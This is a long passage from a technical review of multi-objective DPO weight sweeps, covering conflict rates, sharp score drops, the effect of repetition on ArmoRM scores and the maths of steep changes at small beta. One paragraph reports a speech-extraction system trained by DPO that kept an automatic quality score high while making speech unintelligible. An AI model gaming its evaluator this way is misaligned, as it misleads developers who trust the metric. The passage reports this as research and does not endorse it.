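A weight sweep takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand which objectives compete. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measurements that take little compute. One is the conflict rate, computed on all the training pairs labelled for both objectives. The other is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the reference model's answers. The reference model writes one answer to each of the 400 evaluation prompts, and ArmoRM scores each answer on both objectives. The Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two sets of scores move together.

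The next table compares these measurements with the outcomes. "Improves both" is Tsoi and Dönmez's own count of the weights at which the trained model beats the reference model on both objectives. The last column gives the number of models in each sweep that no other model in the sweep dominates, based on the mean scores above.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Improves both | Models on the front |
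|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.027 | 0.981 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.067 | 0.911 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| More verbosity | 0.226 | −0.162 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Less verbosity | 0.774 | 0.162 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Ranking the five sweeps by conflict rate gives the right order in both respects. When conflicts are rare, one model scores best on every objective, so the choice of weight involves no real trade-off. As conflicts become common, nearly every weight gives a different compromise that somebody might want.

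This evidence is encouraging but thin. The two verbosity rows come from the same labels with the sign reversed, so their conflict rates add up to 1 and their correlations are equal in size but opposite in sign. That leaves four independent pairs of objectives. On UltraFeedback, the measurements predicted joint improvement but no model achieved it, though long and repetitive answers distorted those scores.

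The correlation does less well than the conflict rate. It is slightly positive for less verbosity, the pair with the clearest trade-off. A short calculation suggests why. When training moves a model only a little from its reference, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem implies that the average reward on objective 2 changes by approximately

$$\Delta_2 \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(w\,\rho\,s_1 s_2 + (1-w)\,s_2^2\Big)$$

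Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards among the reference model's possible responses to a prompt, ρ is the correlation between the rewards, and *w* is the weight on objective 1. If s₁ = s₂, the change in objective 2's score is proportional to *w*ρ + (1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.8, this is 1 when ρ = 1, so objective 2 gains as much as it would with all the weight. When ρ = 0, it is 0.2, so objective 2 gains a fifth as much. When ρ = −0.65, it is −0.32, so objective 2 scores worse than in the reference model, as it does at this correlation for any *w* above about 0.61.

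This formula uses the correlation across different responses to the same prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez's correlation uses one response per prompt, so it also reflects differences between prompts. For example, a model that knows some subjects much better than others might give answers that are both more helpful and more concise on the familiar subjects. This would produce a positive correlation, even if making any one of those answers longer would make it more helpful. The conflict rate avoids this problem because it compares two responses to one prompt, but it measures only how often the objectives disagree, not by how much.

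Lee and colleagues made a similar measurement for models they trained with reinforcement learning. They generated responses with the fine-tuned starting model and measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the rankings matched for only 26 per cent of pairs, and the rank correlation of the scores was about −0.65. The rankings matched for 36 to 38 per cent of pairs for humour and helpfulness, and for 44 per cent for the quality and faithfulness of summaries, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

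After training, the dialogue objectives gave long fronts and the summary objectives gave a short one. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, the front of their weight-conditioned model shrank to a single point, and even separate models for each weight differed only slightly. They attribute this to the two rewards being nearly independent. Under the approximation above, independence alone would not explain the result, because each objective's gain still depends on its own weight. Another possible cause is that the starting model's summaries differ little on either reward, which would leave training with little to select from.

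### Separating the pairs that conflict

If a high conflict rate predicts a trade-off, removing the conflicting pairs might remove the trade-off too. Tsoi and Dönmez tried this by dividing the pairs with two labels into those on which the objectives agree and those on which they disagree. They kept the helpfulness pairs as they were and retrained only the margin model, on one subset or the other, before training new MODPO models. The results for less verbosity, again with helpfulness first, were:

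| Pairs used for the margin model | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with both labels | 0.609 / 0.317 | 0.608 / 0.317 | 0.626 / 0.345 | 0.693 / 0.518 |
| Less verbose response is more helpful | 0.691 / 0.419 | 0.694 / 0.426 | 0.695 / 0.441 | 0.701 / 0.518 |
| More verbose response is more helpful | 0.581 / 0.305 | 0.555 / 0.277 | 0.613 / 0.343 | 0.670 / 0.462 |

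With the pairs on which concision and helpfulness agree, helpfulness is high at every weight, but the verbosity score at w = 0.1 is almost the same as the reference model's 0.420 and gets worse as the weight rises. With the pairs on which they disagree, the trade-off remains, and helpfulness drops below the reference model's 0.621 at low weights. At w = 0.1, the choice of subset changes helpfulness by 0.110, almost as much as the range of the original sweep, so the data used for the margin can matter about as much as the weight.

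We cannot tell from this experiment whether conflict causes the trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez call the results descriptive because the subsets differ in size and content; the conflict rate implies about 3,500 pairs in the agreeing subset and 12,100 in the other. A more serious problem is that the split changes the objective itself as well as the amount of conflict. If the less verbose response is the more helpful one in every training pair, a margin model cannot distinguish concision from helpfulness and may learn to reward helpfulness instead. In the opposite subset, it may learn to reward unhelpful answers. We would expect this change in the objective to produce the pattern in the table.

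In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew training sets of equal size in which 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the pairs conflict. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails, where 54 per cent of all pairs conflict, and correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer. They tested MODPO and a method that trains one DPO model per objective and averages the models' parameters.

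A larger share of conflicting pairs lowered the whole front for both methods and both datasets, and the losses were larger for helpfulness and harmlessness. When 90 per cent of pairs conflicted, the averaged models were hardly better than the reference model. The objectives are the same on both fronts, so where the low-conflict front lies above the high-conflict one, better models were attainable than those on the lower front. The trade-off between the objectives therefore does not explain all of the loss seen with conflicting data.

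A drawback of less conflict was a narrower range of scores across the weights. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the data became less varied. There is a simpler explanation for the extreme case where no pairs conflict. Both objectives then have identical labels, so the two DPO models that the averaging method combines learn from the same data, and changing the weight makes almost no difference.

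Conflicting pairs can also be useful. Vu and colleagues compared their method for choosing which labels to buy with a version that skips conflicting pairs and spends the same budget on others, and concluded that informative conflicts improve training. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because they varied only the share of conflicts, whereas Vu and colleagues' method picks pairs by how much the model can learn from them. A model can learn where the objectives differ from a moderate number of well-chosen conflicts, but a dataset made up almost entirely of conflicts contains few examples of a response that is better on both.

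Even when two objectives disagree about which of two responses is better, a third response may beat the reference model on both. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives results for a subset of data on which the helpfulness and honesty labels always disagree. The base model scored 0.580 on helpfulness and 0.304 on honesty. MODPO raised these scores to 0.613 and 0.339, but a single DPO model that learned from both sets of labels through the same output layer fell to 0.340 and 0.073. The conflict was the same for both methods, so the collapse came from how the model was trained, not from an incompatibility between helpfulness and honesty.

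### Empathy and safety in replies to patients

Two models from Beikzadeh and colleagues' psychotherapy study show what happens when a second objective gets half the weight, although the study did not include a full sweep of weights. The researchers started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained it on 2,379 requests for help from Reddit's mental health forums, and used another 600 for testing. They compared two models' replies to a request by having GPT-5 play 50 patients, each based on the survey answers of a real person with a recent mental health disorder. The reply chosen by most of these simulated patients won. A model's win rate is its average over matches against six other models.

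The model trained with DPO on empathy alone won 93.6 per cent of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8 per cent on safety. MODPO with equal weights on the two objectives won 77.6 per cent on empathy and 62.6 per cent on safety, which is 16 points lower on empathy and about 15 points higher on safety. The researchers tuned the training settings, including beta, separately for each type of model, so the weight was not the only difference between the two.

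The empathy-only model ranked fourth of the seven on safety, ahead of the base model. Its safety win rate was below 50 per cent because three of its opponents had also trained on safety. In this case, putting all the weight on empathy gave up most of an attainable gain in safety but did not make the model less safe than it was at the start.

In the second phase, Beikzadeh and colleagues added more objectives. One model had six: empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust, patient autonomy and safety. Another left out active listening, and a third replaced the therapeutic criteria with four general principles of good conversation, plus safety. The three models had average safety win rates between 51.8 and 53.7 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for the base model. These differences from the base model were not statistically significant.

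It would be wrong to conclude from these averages alone that safety fell from 62.6 per cent with two objectives to about 52 with six. The second phase had only four models, three of them trained in similar ways, and models of similar safety win about half of their matches against each other. The results against a common opponent are a fairer comparison:

| Model | Average safety win rate | Opponents in the average | Safety win rate against the base model |
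|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and safety | 62.6% | Six | 69.8% |
| Six objectives | 52.3% | Three | About 54% |

The advantage over the base model shrank considerably. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training pressure being divided among more objectives, but the ordinary effect of a lower weight could produce the same result. If six objectives shared the weight equally, safety would get 0.17 instead of 0.5. Overlap between the other objectives makes this worse, because objectives that duplicate each other behave like one objective with their combined weight. Adding several similar criteria with equal weights therefore effectively reduces the weight on safety. The researchers dropped active listening from one model because its preference pairs largely duplicated those of other criteria.

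The six-objective model did improve a lot in other evaluations. When GPT-5's simulated patients judged replies as a whole, it won 74.1 per cent of its comparisons and the base model won 1.1 per cent. Six licensed clinicians also compared these two models on 100 of the test requests. They preferred the six-objective model on every criterion, though by a smaller margin on safety than on the five therapeutic criteria.

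Safety was hard to judge, however. Agreement among the clinicians was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On requests where the clinicians had a majority view, GPT-5 matched it 71.6 per cent of the time, while individual clinicians matched the majority of their colleagues 80 per cent. With an evaluator this uncertain, a 54 per cent win rate is weak evidence that the six-objective model is safer than the base model.

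## Do scores fall sharply past a certain weight?

Several published sweeps contain a drop in score much steeper than the changes on either side of it, most clearly in the appendix of Tsoi and Dönmez. None of these drops is good evidence of a fixed weight beyond which scores collapse. Some shrink or disappear when the length of the training examples changes, and others are hard to distinguish from chance.

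### Correctness with short training examples

Tsoi and Dönmez also ran their HelpSteer sweeps with a limit of 512 tokens per training example, which keeps only about a third of the pairs. The table shows two of these sweeps. Each score cell gives mean helpfulness, then the mean score on the other objective.

| Weight on helpfulness | Correctness sweep | Average words | Coherence sweep | Average words |
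|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.628 / 0.641 | 174 | 0.628 / 0.737 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.677 / 0.681 | 321 | 0.684 / 0.756 | 313 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 / 0.683 | 338 | 0.673 / 0.749 | 376 |
| 0.4 | 0.674 / 0.677 | 374 | 0.651 / 0.729 | 438 |
| 0.6 | 0.621 / 0.626 | 588 | 0.633 / 0.713 | 513 |
| 0.8 | 0.623 / 0.627 | 550 | 0.628 / 0.710 | 520 |
| 0.9 | 0.614 / 0.619 | 597 | 0.619 / 0.698 | 560 |

In the correctness sweep, both scores fall by about 0.05 between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, from clearly above the reference model to slightly below it. They hardly change below 0.4 or above 0.6, so the drop fits the definition of a threshold. It is also degradation, because the model at a weight of 0.2 beats every other model in the sweep on both scores.

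In the correctness sweep, average length jumps at the same step, from 374 to 588 words. In the coherence sweep, length grows gradually and the scores fall gradually. Across the twelve trained models in the table, average length and helpfulness have a correlation of −0.99, and helpfulness is about 0.025 lower for each extra 100 words. Length and score are therefore related in nearly the same way in both sweeps.

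An average of 588 words is longer than any training example that fits in 512 tokens, so these models often wrote answers longer than any they saw in fine-tuning. The average may also combine normal answers with runaway ones, in which a model starts repeating itself and can continue until it reaches the 2,560-token generation limit. If normal answers had 200 words and runaway answers had 1,700, an increase in runaway answers from 12 to 26 per cent would explain the whole jump.

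The drop does not occur with the 2,048-token limit. As the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, helpfulness falls by only 0.008 and average length grows from 315 to 348 words. The threshold therefore cannot come from the helpfulness and correctness objectives themselves.

The other sweeps suggest that the low scores come from ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which they all approach as the helpfulness weight nears 1. At 0.9, all five HelpSteer sweeps with the 512-token limit have helpfulness scores between 0.604 and 0.624 and average lengths between 536 and 626 words. DPO on the short pairs apparently leads to long answers that score no better than the reference model's. A low helpfulness weight avoids this, at least when the other objective is correctness or coherence.

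Chance may also have made the drop look sharper. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained parts of two sweeps with the 512-token limit, using slightly different data for the margin model, and some scores changed by as much as 0.044, nearly the size of the drop. However, the three models before the drop have very similar scores, and so do the three after it, which would be unlikely if each score varied independently by that much. But the runs share a random seed and a margin model, so they are not independent. Tsoi and Dönmez also kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, so models at neighbouring weights may have trained for different numbers of steps.

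### Verbosity when training for concise answers

The sweep that rewards less verbosity has an even larger jump at the 512-token limit. Between helpfulness weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the verbosity score rises from 0.442 to 0.597 and average length from 182 to 416 words. Despite the extra length, ArmoRM's helpfulness score falls slightly, from 0.660 to 0.649.

A rise of 0.155 is much too large to dismiss as chance. In the repeated runs, the verbosity score goes from 0.398 at a weight of 0.4 to 0.588 at 0.8, almost the same rise as in the original runs. The repeated runs include no model at 0.6, so they cannot confirm that most of the rise comes after that weight.

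The next table compares the increase in the verbosity score under three conditions. For the last column, Tsoi and Dönmez had the models from the middle column generate new answers under settings that limit repetition.

| Change in helpfulness weight | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit | 2,048-token limit, less repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | +0.025 | +0.054 | +0.046 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.058 | +0.085 | +0.096 |
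| 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.155 | +0.092 | +0.079 |

With the longer limit, the last two steps are almost equal. With less repetition, the steepest step is from 0.4 to 0.6. Verbosity depends strongly on the weight in all three columns, but a developer could not use these results to name a weight at which it starts to rise sharply.

Whether a change looks sharp also depends on the scale. At the 2,048-token limit, average length is 46, 84, 125 and 217 words at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each step multiplies length by between 1.5 and 1.8, so growth is fairly steady on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, length seems to turn sharply upward after 0.6, because the last step adds 92 words and the earlier two add 38 and 41.

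### Helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven weights

A threshold would matter most for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a small increase in the helpfulness weight could then make a model much more dangerous. Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF at six weights, and then at five weights in between to test ways of covering the range with less compute. The eleven weights are 0.1 apart. The scores below are averages over answers to the prompts from 700 held-out response pairs. A higher reward means a more helpful answer, and a higher cost means a more harmful one.

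| Weight on helpfulness | Reward | Change | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | – | −2.37 | – |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | +2.02 | 2.53 | +4.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | +1.21 | 2.10 | −0.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | +0.25 | 5.54 | +3.44 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | +1.18 | 5.82 | +0.28 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | +1.04 | 7.94 | +2.12 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | +1.01 | 9.86 | +1.92 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | −0.93 | 10.58 | +0.72 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | +2.26 | 11.76 | +1.18 |
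| 0.9 | 4.75 | −1.05 | 11.97 | +0.21 |
| 1 | 8.48 | +3.73 | 13.20 | +1.23 |

Harm increases most between weights of 0 and 0.1, and helpfulness increases most between 0.9 and 1. Neither increase is convincing evidence of a threshold. The model at 0 is the margin model, which was trained with ordinary DPO, so moving from 0 to 0.1 changes the training procedure as well as the weight.

At the other end of the sweep, reward falls at 0.7 and again at 0.9, even though the weight on helpfulness is increasing. The low score at 0.9 makes the rise from 0.9 to 1 look larger. Without the 0.9 model, reward rises by 2.68 between 0.8 and 1, or 1.34 per 0.1 of weight, not far from the average of 1.07 over the whole sweep.

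The sweep has only one run per weight, but the scatter of scores across neighbouring weights gives a rough estimate of the noise. If the true curve is nearly straight over any three neighbouring weights, scores from repeated runs at the same weight would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, for both reward and cost. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The largest step exceeds the average step by 2.7 points for reward and 3.3 for cost, or roughly two standard deviations. The largest of ten steps would be that big fairly often by chance.

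The overall shape of the curve is more reliable than any one step. About 79 per cent of the total increase in measured harm has happened by a helpfulness weight of 0.6, and the curve flattens after that, so there is no wide safe range followed by a sharp rise. For this model and dataset, a developer should expect raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 to add more harm than raising it from 0.8 to 1.

### How repetition distorted the UltraFeedback results

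On UltraFeedback, scores are poor at every weight, not just past a certain one. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models for helpfulness and a second objective (honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness). With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, every model scored worse than the reference model on the second objective at both training limits.

Many of these answers were extremely long and repetitive. With the 2,048-token limit, their average length ranged from 599 to 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference model. Between 88 and 97 per cent of them contained a repeated sequence of four words or tokens, compared with 48 per cent of the reference model's answers.

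Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new answers from the same models, without further training. They applied a penalty that makes a token less likely once it has appeared, and blocked any sequence of four tokens from appearing twice. Average answer length fell by more than half. Averaged over the weights, the score on each objective rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

The honesty results at a helpfulness weight of 0.4 show how much the conclusion depends on these choices. Each score cell lists the helpfulness score first, then the honesty score.

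| Training limit and decoding | Reference model | Trained model | Average words, trained model | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens, greedy | 0.432 / 0.518 | 0.450 / 0.467 | 677 | A trade-off |
| 2,048 tokens, greedy | 0.430 / 0.532 | 0.395 / 0.398 | 862 | Both worse |
| 2,048 tokens, less repetition | 0.442 / 0.535 | 0.548 / 0.548 | 356 | Both better |

The last two rows use the same trained model. With less repetition, every model in the honesty and instruction-following sweeps beat the reference model on both objectives. A developer who looked only at the greedy answers would have concluded that MODPO had failed or that the objectives were incompatible.

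Truthfulness also improved with less repetition, but only to between 0.543 and 0.574, still below the reference model's 0.595. Helpfulness was about 0.10 above the reference model, so training seems to have raised helpfulness while somewhat reducing truthfulness. Truthfulness fell gradually as the weight increased from 0.1 to 0.8, dropping by 0.027 with less repetition, compared with 0.088 under greedy decoding. Most of the apparent effect of the weight therefore disappeared when repetition was reduced.

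It is unclear from the answers why the scores rose, because the new ones differ from the old in length, repetition, wording and content. ArmoRM, which scored both sets, may penalise repetition more than a human reader would. Alternatively, the new answers may really be better, since a model that stops repeating itself may give information it would otherwise have left out.

Length and repetition do not seem to account for the whole change. The HelpSteer models had similar reductions in both, yet on average no HelpSteer sweep changed by more than 0.036 on either objective. The gains also differed between models whose original answers were similar in length and repetition. One UltraFeedback model averaged 599 words and repeated itself in 89 per cent of answers, and its helpfulness rose by 0.080. A HelpSteer model averaged 610 words and repeated itself in 88 per cent of answers, and its helpfulness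 rose by 0.045. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that the labels may contribute, since GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do.

A cleaner test would be to cut each greedy answer where it starts repeating itself and score it again. The remaining text would be unchanged, so a higher score would have to come from removing the repetition. Human ratings of both versions could then show whether ArmoRM's penalty is reasonable.

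Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers only from the models trained with the 2,048-token limit. They did not check the sharp steps in correctness and verbosity at the 512-token limit this way, although both steps coincide with a jump in length.

### Evidence from other sweeps

Outside Tsoi and Dönmez's results, the most consistent sharp drop occurs in models that use tools. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, not DPO, to balance accurate answers against fewer tool calls. Its weight sweep covers mathematics problems (MATH500) and factual questions (NQ), with a different small model for each.

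| Weight on accuracy | MATH500, correct | Tool calls | NQ, correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 0.6 | 41.3% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 47.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 1.0 |

Accuracy rises by more than 6 points between weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on both tasks, then stays within 2 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on NQ. The pattern appears with two models and two tasks, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The paper describes performance as stable over a broad range of weights, which is fair from 0.4 upwards.

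At a weight of 0.2, the models also make fewer tool calls, so the lower accuracy is a trade-off rather than degradation. There are no models with weights between 0.2 and 0.4, so the results fit either a sudden drop or a smooth curve that levels off.

A larger MODPO sweep leaves the question open for a different reason. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) trains nine versions of Llama-3-8B to rewrite news articles, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on limiting polarisation, and uses Gemini to score the results. As that weight rises, both polarisation and engagement fall, with straight-line slopes of −0.76 and −1.42. These slopes give the average change across the range, so they don't show whether either score falls sharply past a certain weight.

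A fitted slope cannot show whether scores fell gradually or sharply. The engagement slope implies a steady fall of 1.14 points between weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The slope would be the same if engagement stayed constant up to 0.5, dropped by 0.85 points between 0.5 and 0.6, and then stayed constant again. The average score at each of the nine weights would distinguish the two cases.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tests loss-weighted DPO at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. In one task, models are trained to write summaries that are both good and short, using 92,858 examples, 60 per cent of which have conflicting labels. With unequal weights, loss weighting generally improved the objective with more weight and worsened the other. For example, a Llama model trained with a weight of 0.8 on quality improved in quality but not in conciseness.

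The main measure in the summary experiment compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two existing summaries. It uses no generated text, so a model cannot lower its score by getting stuck in a loop and producing a runaway answer. Length can still affect the measure, because a longer text usually has a lower total probability. A greater limitation is that the experiment included no weights below 0.2 or above 0.8, so a sharp change near either end would go unnoticed.

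Studies of image generation often test more weights but do not always train a model at each one. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) evaluates eleven ratios of two rewards, each with a model made by merging the parameters of other models. Merging tends to smooth the results. When Tsoi and Dönmez merged neighbouring models from their PKU-SafeRLHF sweep, every merged model scored between the two it came from, on both reward and cost. But the models trained directly at 0.7 and 0.9 each had a lower reward than both of their neighbours. So a smooth curve of merged models is weak evidence that training at each weight would give one too.

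*ParetoSlider* (2026) instead trains one image model that takes the weight as an input. In its examples, colours become gradually more saturated as the weight changes, as when a dress turns from muted grey to bright pink. This is consistent with smooth control, but the examples are selected images, not measurements at closely spaced weights. The paper's main metric, hypervolume, scores the Pareto front as a whole, so it cannot locate a sudden change along it.

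A weight-conditioned model can also have a sharp drop that separate models would not have. *Which Preferences to Train On?* proves that training for the best average over all weights can sacrifice scores on a small range of difficult weights. If this range makes up 10 per cent of the weights, a model that gains 1 point everywhere else and loses 1 point within the range improves its average by 0.8, so training favours it. This drop comes from averaging over weights in training, and a method that protects the score at the worst weight would avoid it.

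Some of the largest reported losses occur when one objective has no weight. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that training only for attractive images makes them match their descriptions less well, and training only for a good match makes them less attractive. Combining rewards avoids both problems. This suggests that giving the second objective some weight helps, but the comparison does not show how much is needed.

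### Sharp changes in beta

Experiments that vary beta give clearer evidence of abrupt change. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports average scores on 11 benchmarks for ordinary DPO at different values of beta. The average is highest at a beta of about 0.02 and falls sharply at smaller values. A smaller beta lets training change the model more, so the drop probably occurs because training damages abilities the model already had.

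The same experiment shows that a sharp drop can come from the training method. *GAW-PO* changes how much each token in a response contributes to the loss, partly to avoid penalising the correct parts of a rejected response. With this change, performance continues to improve as beta falls through the range where ordinary DPO gets worse. A sharp drop in a weight sweep could also come from the loss rather than the objectives. But beta and the objective weight do different things, so a threshold in one is not evidence for a threshold in the other.

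*MedicalDPO* (2026) examines a weight more directly, though it analyses gradients rather than comparing final scores across a range of weights. It trains a model to turn CT scans into PET images, adding a second loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the DPO loss. A small training step on the combined loss no longer lowers the DPO loss if λ is too large, and no longer lowers the second loss if λ is too small. For one of three random samples of the training data, the step lowers both losses only when λ is between 13.25 and 23.99.

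These bounds limit which weights are useful, but crossing one need not cause a sharp change. To a first approximation, the effect of one step on each loss is linear in λ, so the loss falls slowly just inside a bound and rises slowly just outside it. This calculation covers only a single small step, and the effects of thousands of steps could add up differently.

### What would establish a threshold

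The most important missing evidence is repeated training, with several random seeds at each weight near the suspected threshold. If scores vary between runs by about 1 point, as they seem to in the PKU-SafeRLHF sweep, five runs at each of two weights would give the difference between their averages a standard error of about 0.6. A step of 3.7 points would then be clear, but a step of 1 point would remain uncertain. The confidence intervals that Tsoi and Dönmez report account for the choice of test prompts but not for the randomness of training.

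Repeating a whole sweep would take a lot of compute. Training for their study took about 985 GPU-hours with one seed per model. Running one sweep and then repeating only the weights on either side of the steepest step would take less. The size of that step should be estimated from the repeats alone, using new seeds, because the original runs are likely to exaggerate a step chosen for being large.

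Testing more closely spaced weights would show whether a drop is abrupt or only looks that way because the weights are far apart. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports a similar check for beta. At four values of beta, the average KL divergence per token after training was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54, and the fall at the end looked like an anomaly. A denser set of values showed a peak at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003, where the paper's mathematical model had predicted one, so training was not unstable. For the correctness sweep, models at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would show whether the drop is concentrated in one small interval.

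The measurement also needs checking with a second evaluator, preferably one trained on different data, which should show the same sharp drop. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) uses DPO to train a system that isolates one person's voice from a recording. When the preference pairs came from an automatic score of sound quality, that score stayed high while the speech became unintelligible. The system had removed low frequencies and parts of consonants that the evaluator treated as distortion. A sweep scored only for sound quality would not have shown the loss of intelligibility.

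Studies should also report length and repetition at every weight and test at least two ways of generating answers. A measure that needs no generated answers would help separate a change in the model from a change that arises as it generates text. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) uses fixed test items for this purpose while varying beta. It compares the model's length-adjusted log-probabilities for right and wrong answers and reports abrupt transitions where the sign of the difference changes.

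A sharp drop requires an abrupt change in the underlying difference, not only a change of sign. A difference that declines steadily from +0.1 to −0.1 also passes through zero, and a pass-or-fail score would make that small decline look like a sudden failure. If the abrupt change occurred at nearly the same weight across seeds, evaluators and decoding methods, a developer would have good reason to treat that weight as a limit for that model and training set.

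## Why can a small change of weight change behaviour so much?

Scores measured at different weights also reflect chance, unfinished training and the evaluator's errors. To isolate the weight's effect, we can assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the weighted-sum problem. Scores then change smoothly as the weight rises, but the change can be very steep when beta is small.

### The slope of a score

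The optimum for the combined reward, from which Zhou and colleagues derive MODPO, is

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Raising *w* slightly makes a response more probable if its *r*₁ − *r*₂ is above average, and less probable otherwise. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the exact rate:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\log \pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big((r_1 - r_2) - \mathbb{E}_w(r_1 - r_2)\Big)$$

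The subtracted average comes from the rescaling factor Z_w(x). Multiplying both sides by π_w(y|x) and the reward for objective *k*, then summing over responses, gives the slope of that objective's expected score:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w(r_k) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(r_k,\; r_1 - r_2)$$

The covariance is taken over the trained model's possible responses to one prompt. It is positive if responses with a high *r*ₖ also tend to have a high *r*₁ − *r*₂. The slope for a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its prompts. With bounded rewards and a positive beta, the slope is finite at every weight, so the score cannot jump.

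Objective 1's slope minus objective 2's is the variance of *r*₁ − *r*₂ divided by beta, which is never negative. Raising *w* therefore never lowers objective 1's score relative to objective 2's, though it can lower both scores.

### The same pair at two values of beta

For the worked pair with reward gaps of +1 and −2, the combined gap is 3*w* − 2. If the reference model produces only A and B, each equally often, the optimal model produces A with probability σ((3*w* − 2)/β).

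| Weight on objective 1 (w) | Chance of A, β = 0.5 | Chance of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 98% |
| 1 | 88% | over 99.9% |

When the weight increases from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of A rises by 15 percentage points if beta is 0.5 and by 61 points if beta is 0.1. Both columns use the same rewards, reference model and weights.

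If *p* is the chance of A, the slope of *p* with respect to the weight is 3*p*(1 − *p*)/β. The slope is greatest when the two responses are equally likely and close to zero when the model almost always picks the same one. With β = 0.1, the chance of A goes from 10 to 90 per cent within a range of about 0.15 in the weight. A larger β makes the change more gradual, but it also weakens the effect of extreme weights. With β = 0.5, the chance of A is only 88 per cent at a weight of 1.

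GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identify the same mechanism in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which explains why reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied. Adding a fixed amount to one response's reward multiplies its odds against another response by a fixed factor. They find that at a beta of 0.001, the optimal model gives almost all its probability to a single response.

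The effect also occurs under loss weighting, not only when rewards are combined before training. With loss weighting at β = 0.1, the optimum for this pair goes from 37 to 87 per cent over the same step, because a small β also magnifies differences in the averaged preference probabilities.

There is also a general limit on how steep the change can be. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves one for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favours responses the reference model finds probable, as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows. The extra term does not depend on *w*, so Xu's limit carries over. If *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest values of *r*₁ − *r*₂ among the responses, a change of Δw can move the probability of any response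 by at most

$$\frac{R\,\Delta w}{4\beta}$$

For the worked pair, *R* is 3, so the change can be at most 75 points at β = 0.1 and 15 points at β = 0.5. The actual changes, 61 and 15 points, are close to these limits because this step includes the weight at which the two responses are equally likely.

That weight depends on the reference model as well as the rewards. If the reference model produces B a hundred times as often as A, the two become equally likely at *w* = 0.82 when β = 0.1, rather than at 0.667. With β = 0.5, A is less likely than B at every weight. A developer who changes the reference model or β may therefore need a different weight to get the same behaviour.

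Evenly spaced weights can also miss the whole transition. With β = 0.1, a sweep at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives four models that rarely or never write A and two that almost always do. To get models that write A 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time, a developer would need weights of about 0.63, 0.67 and 0.70. *SURF* (2026) treats this uneven coverage as a bias in weighted sums and proposes a correction.

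### Why average scores may change more gently

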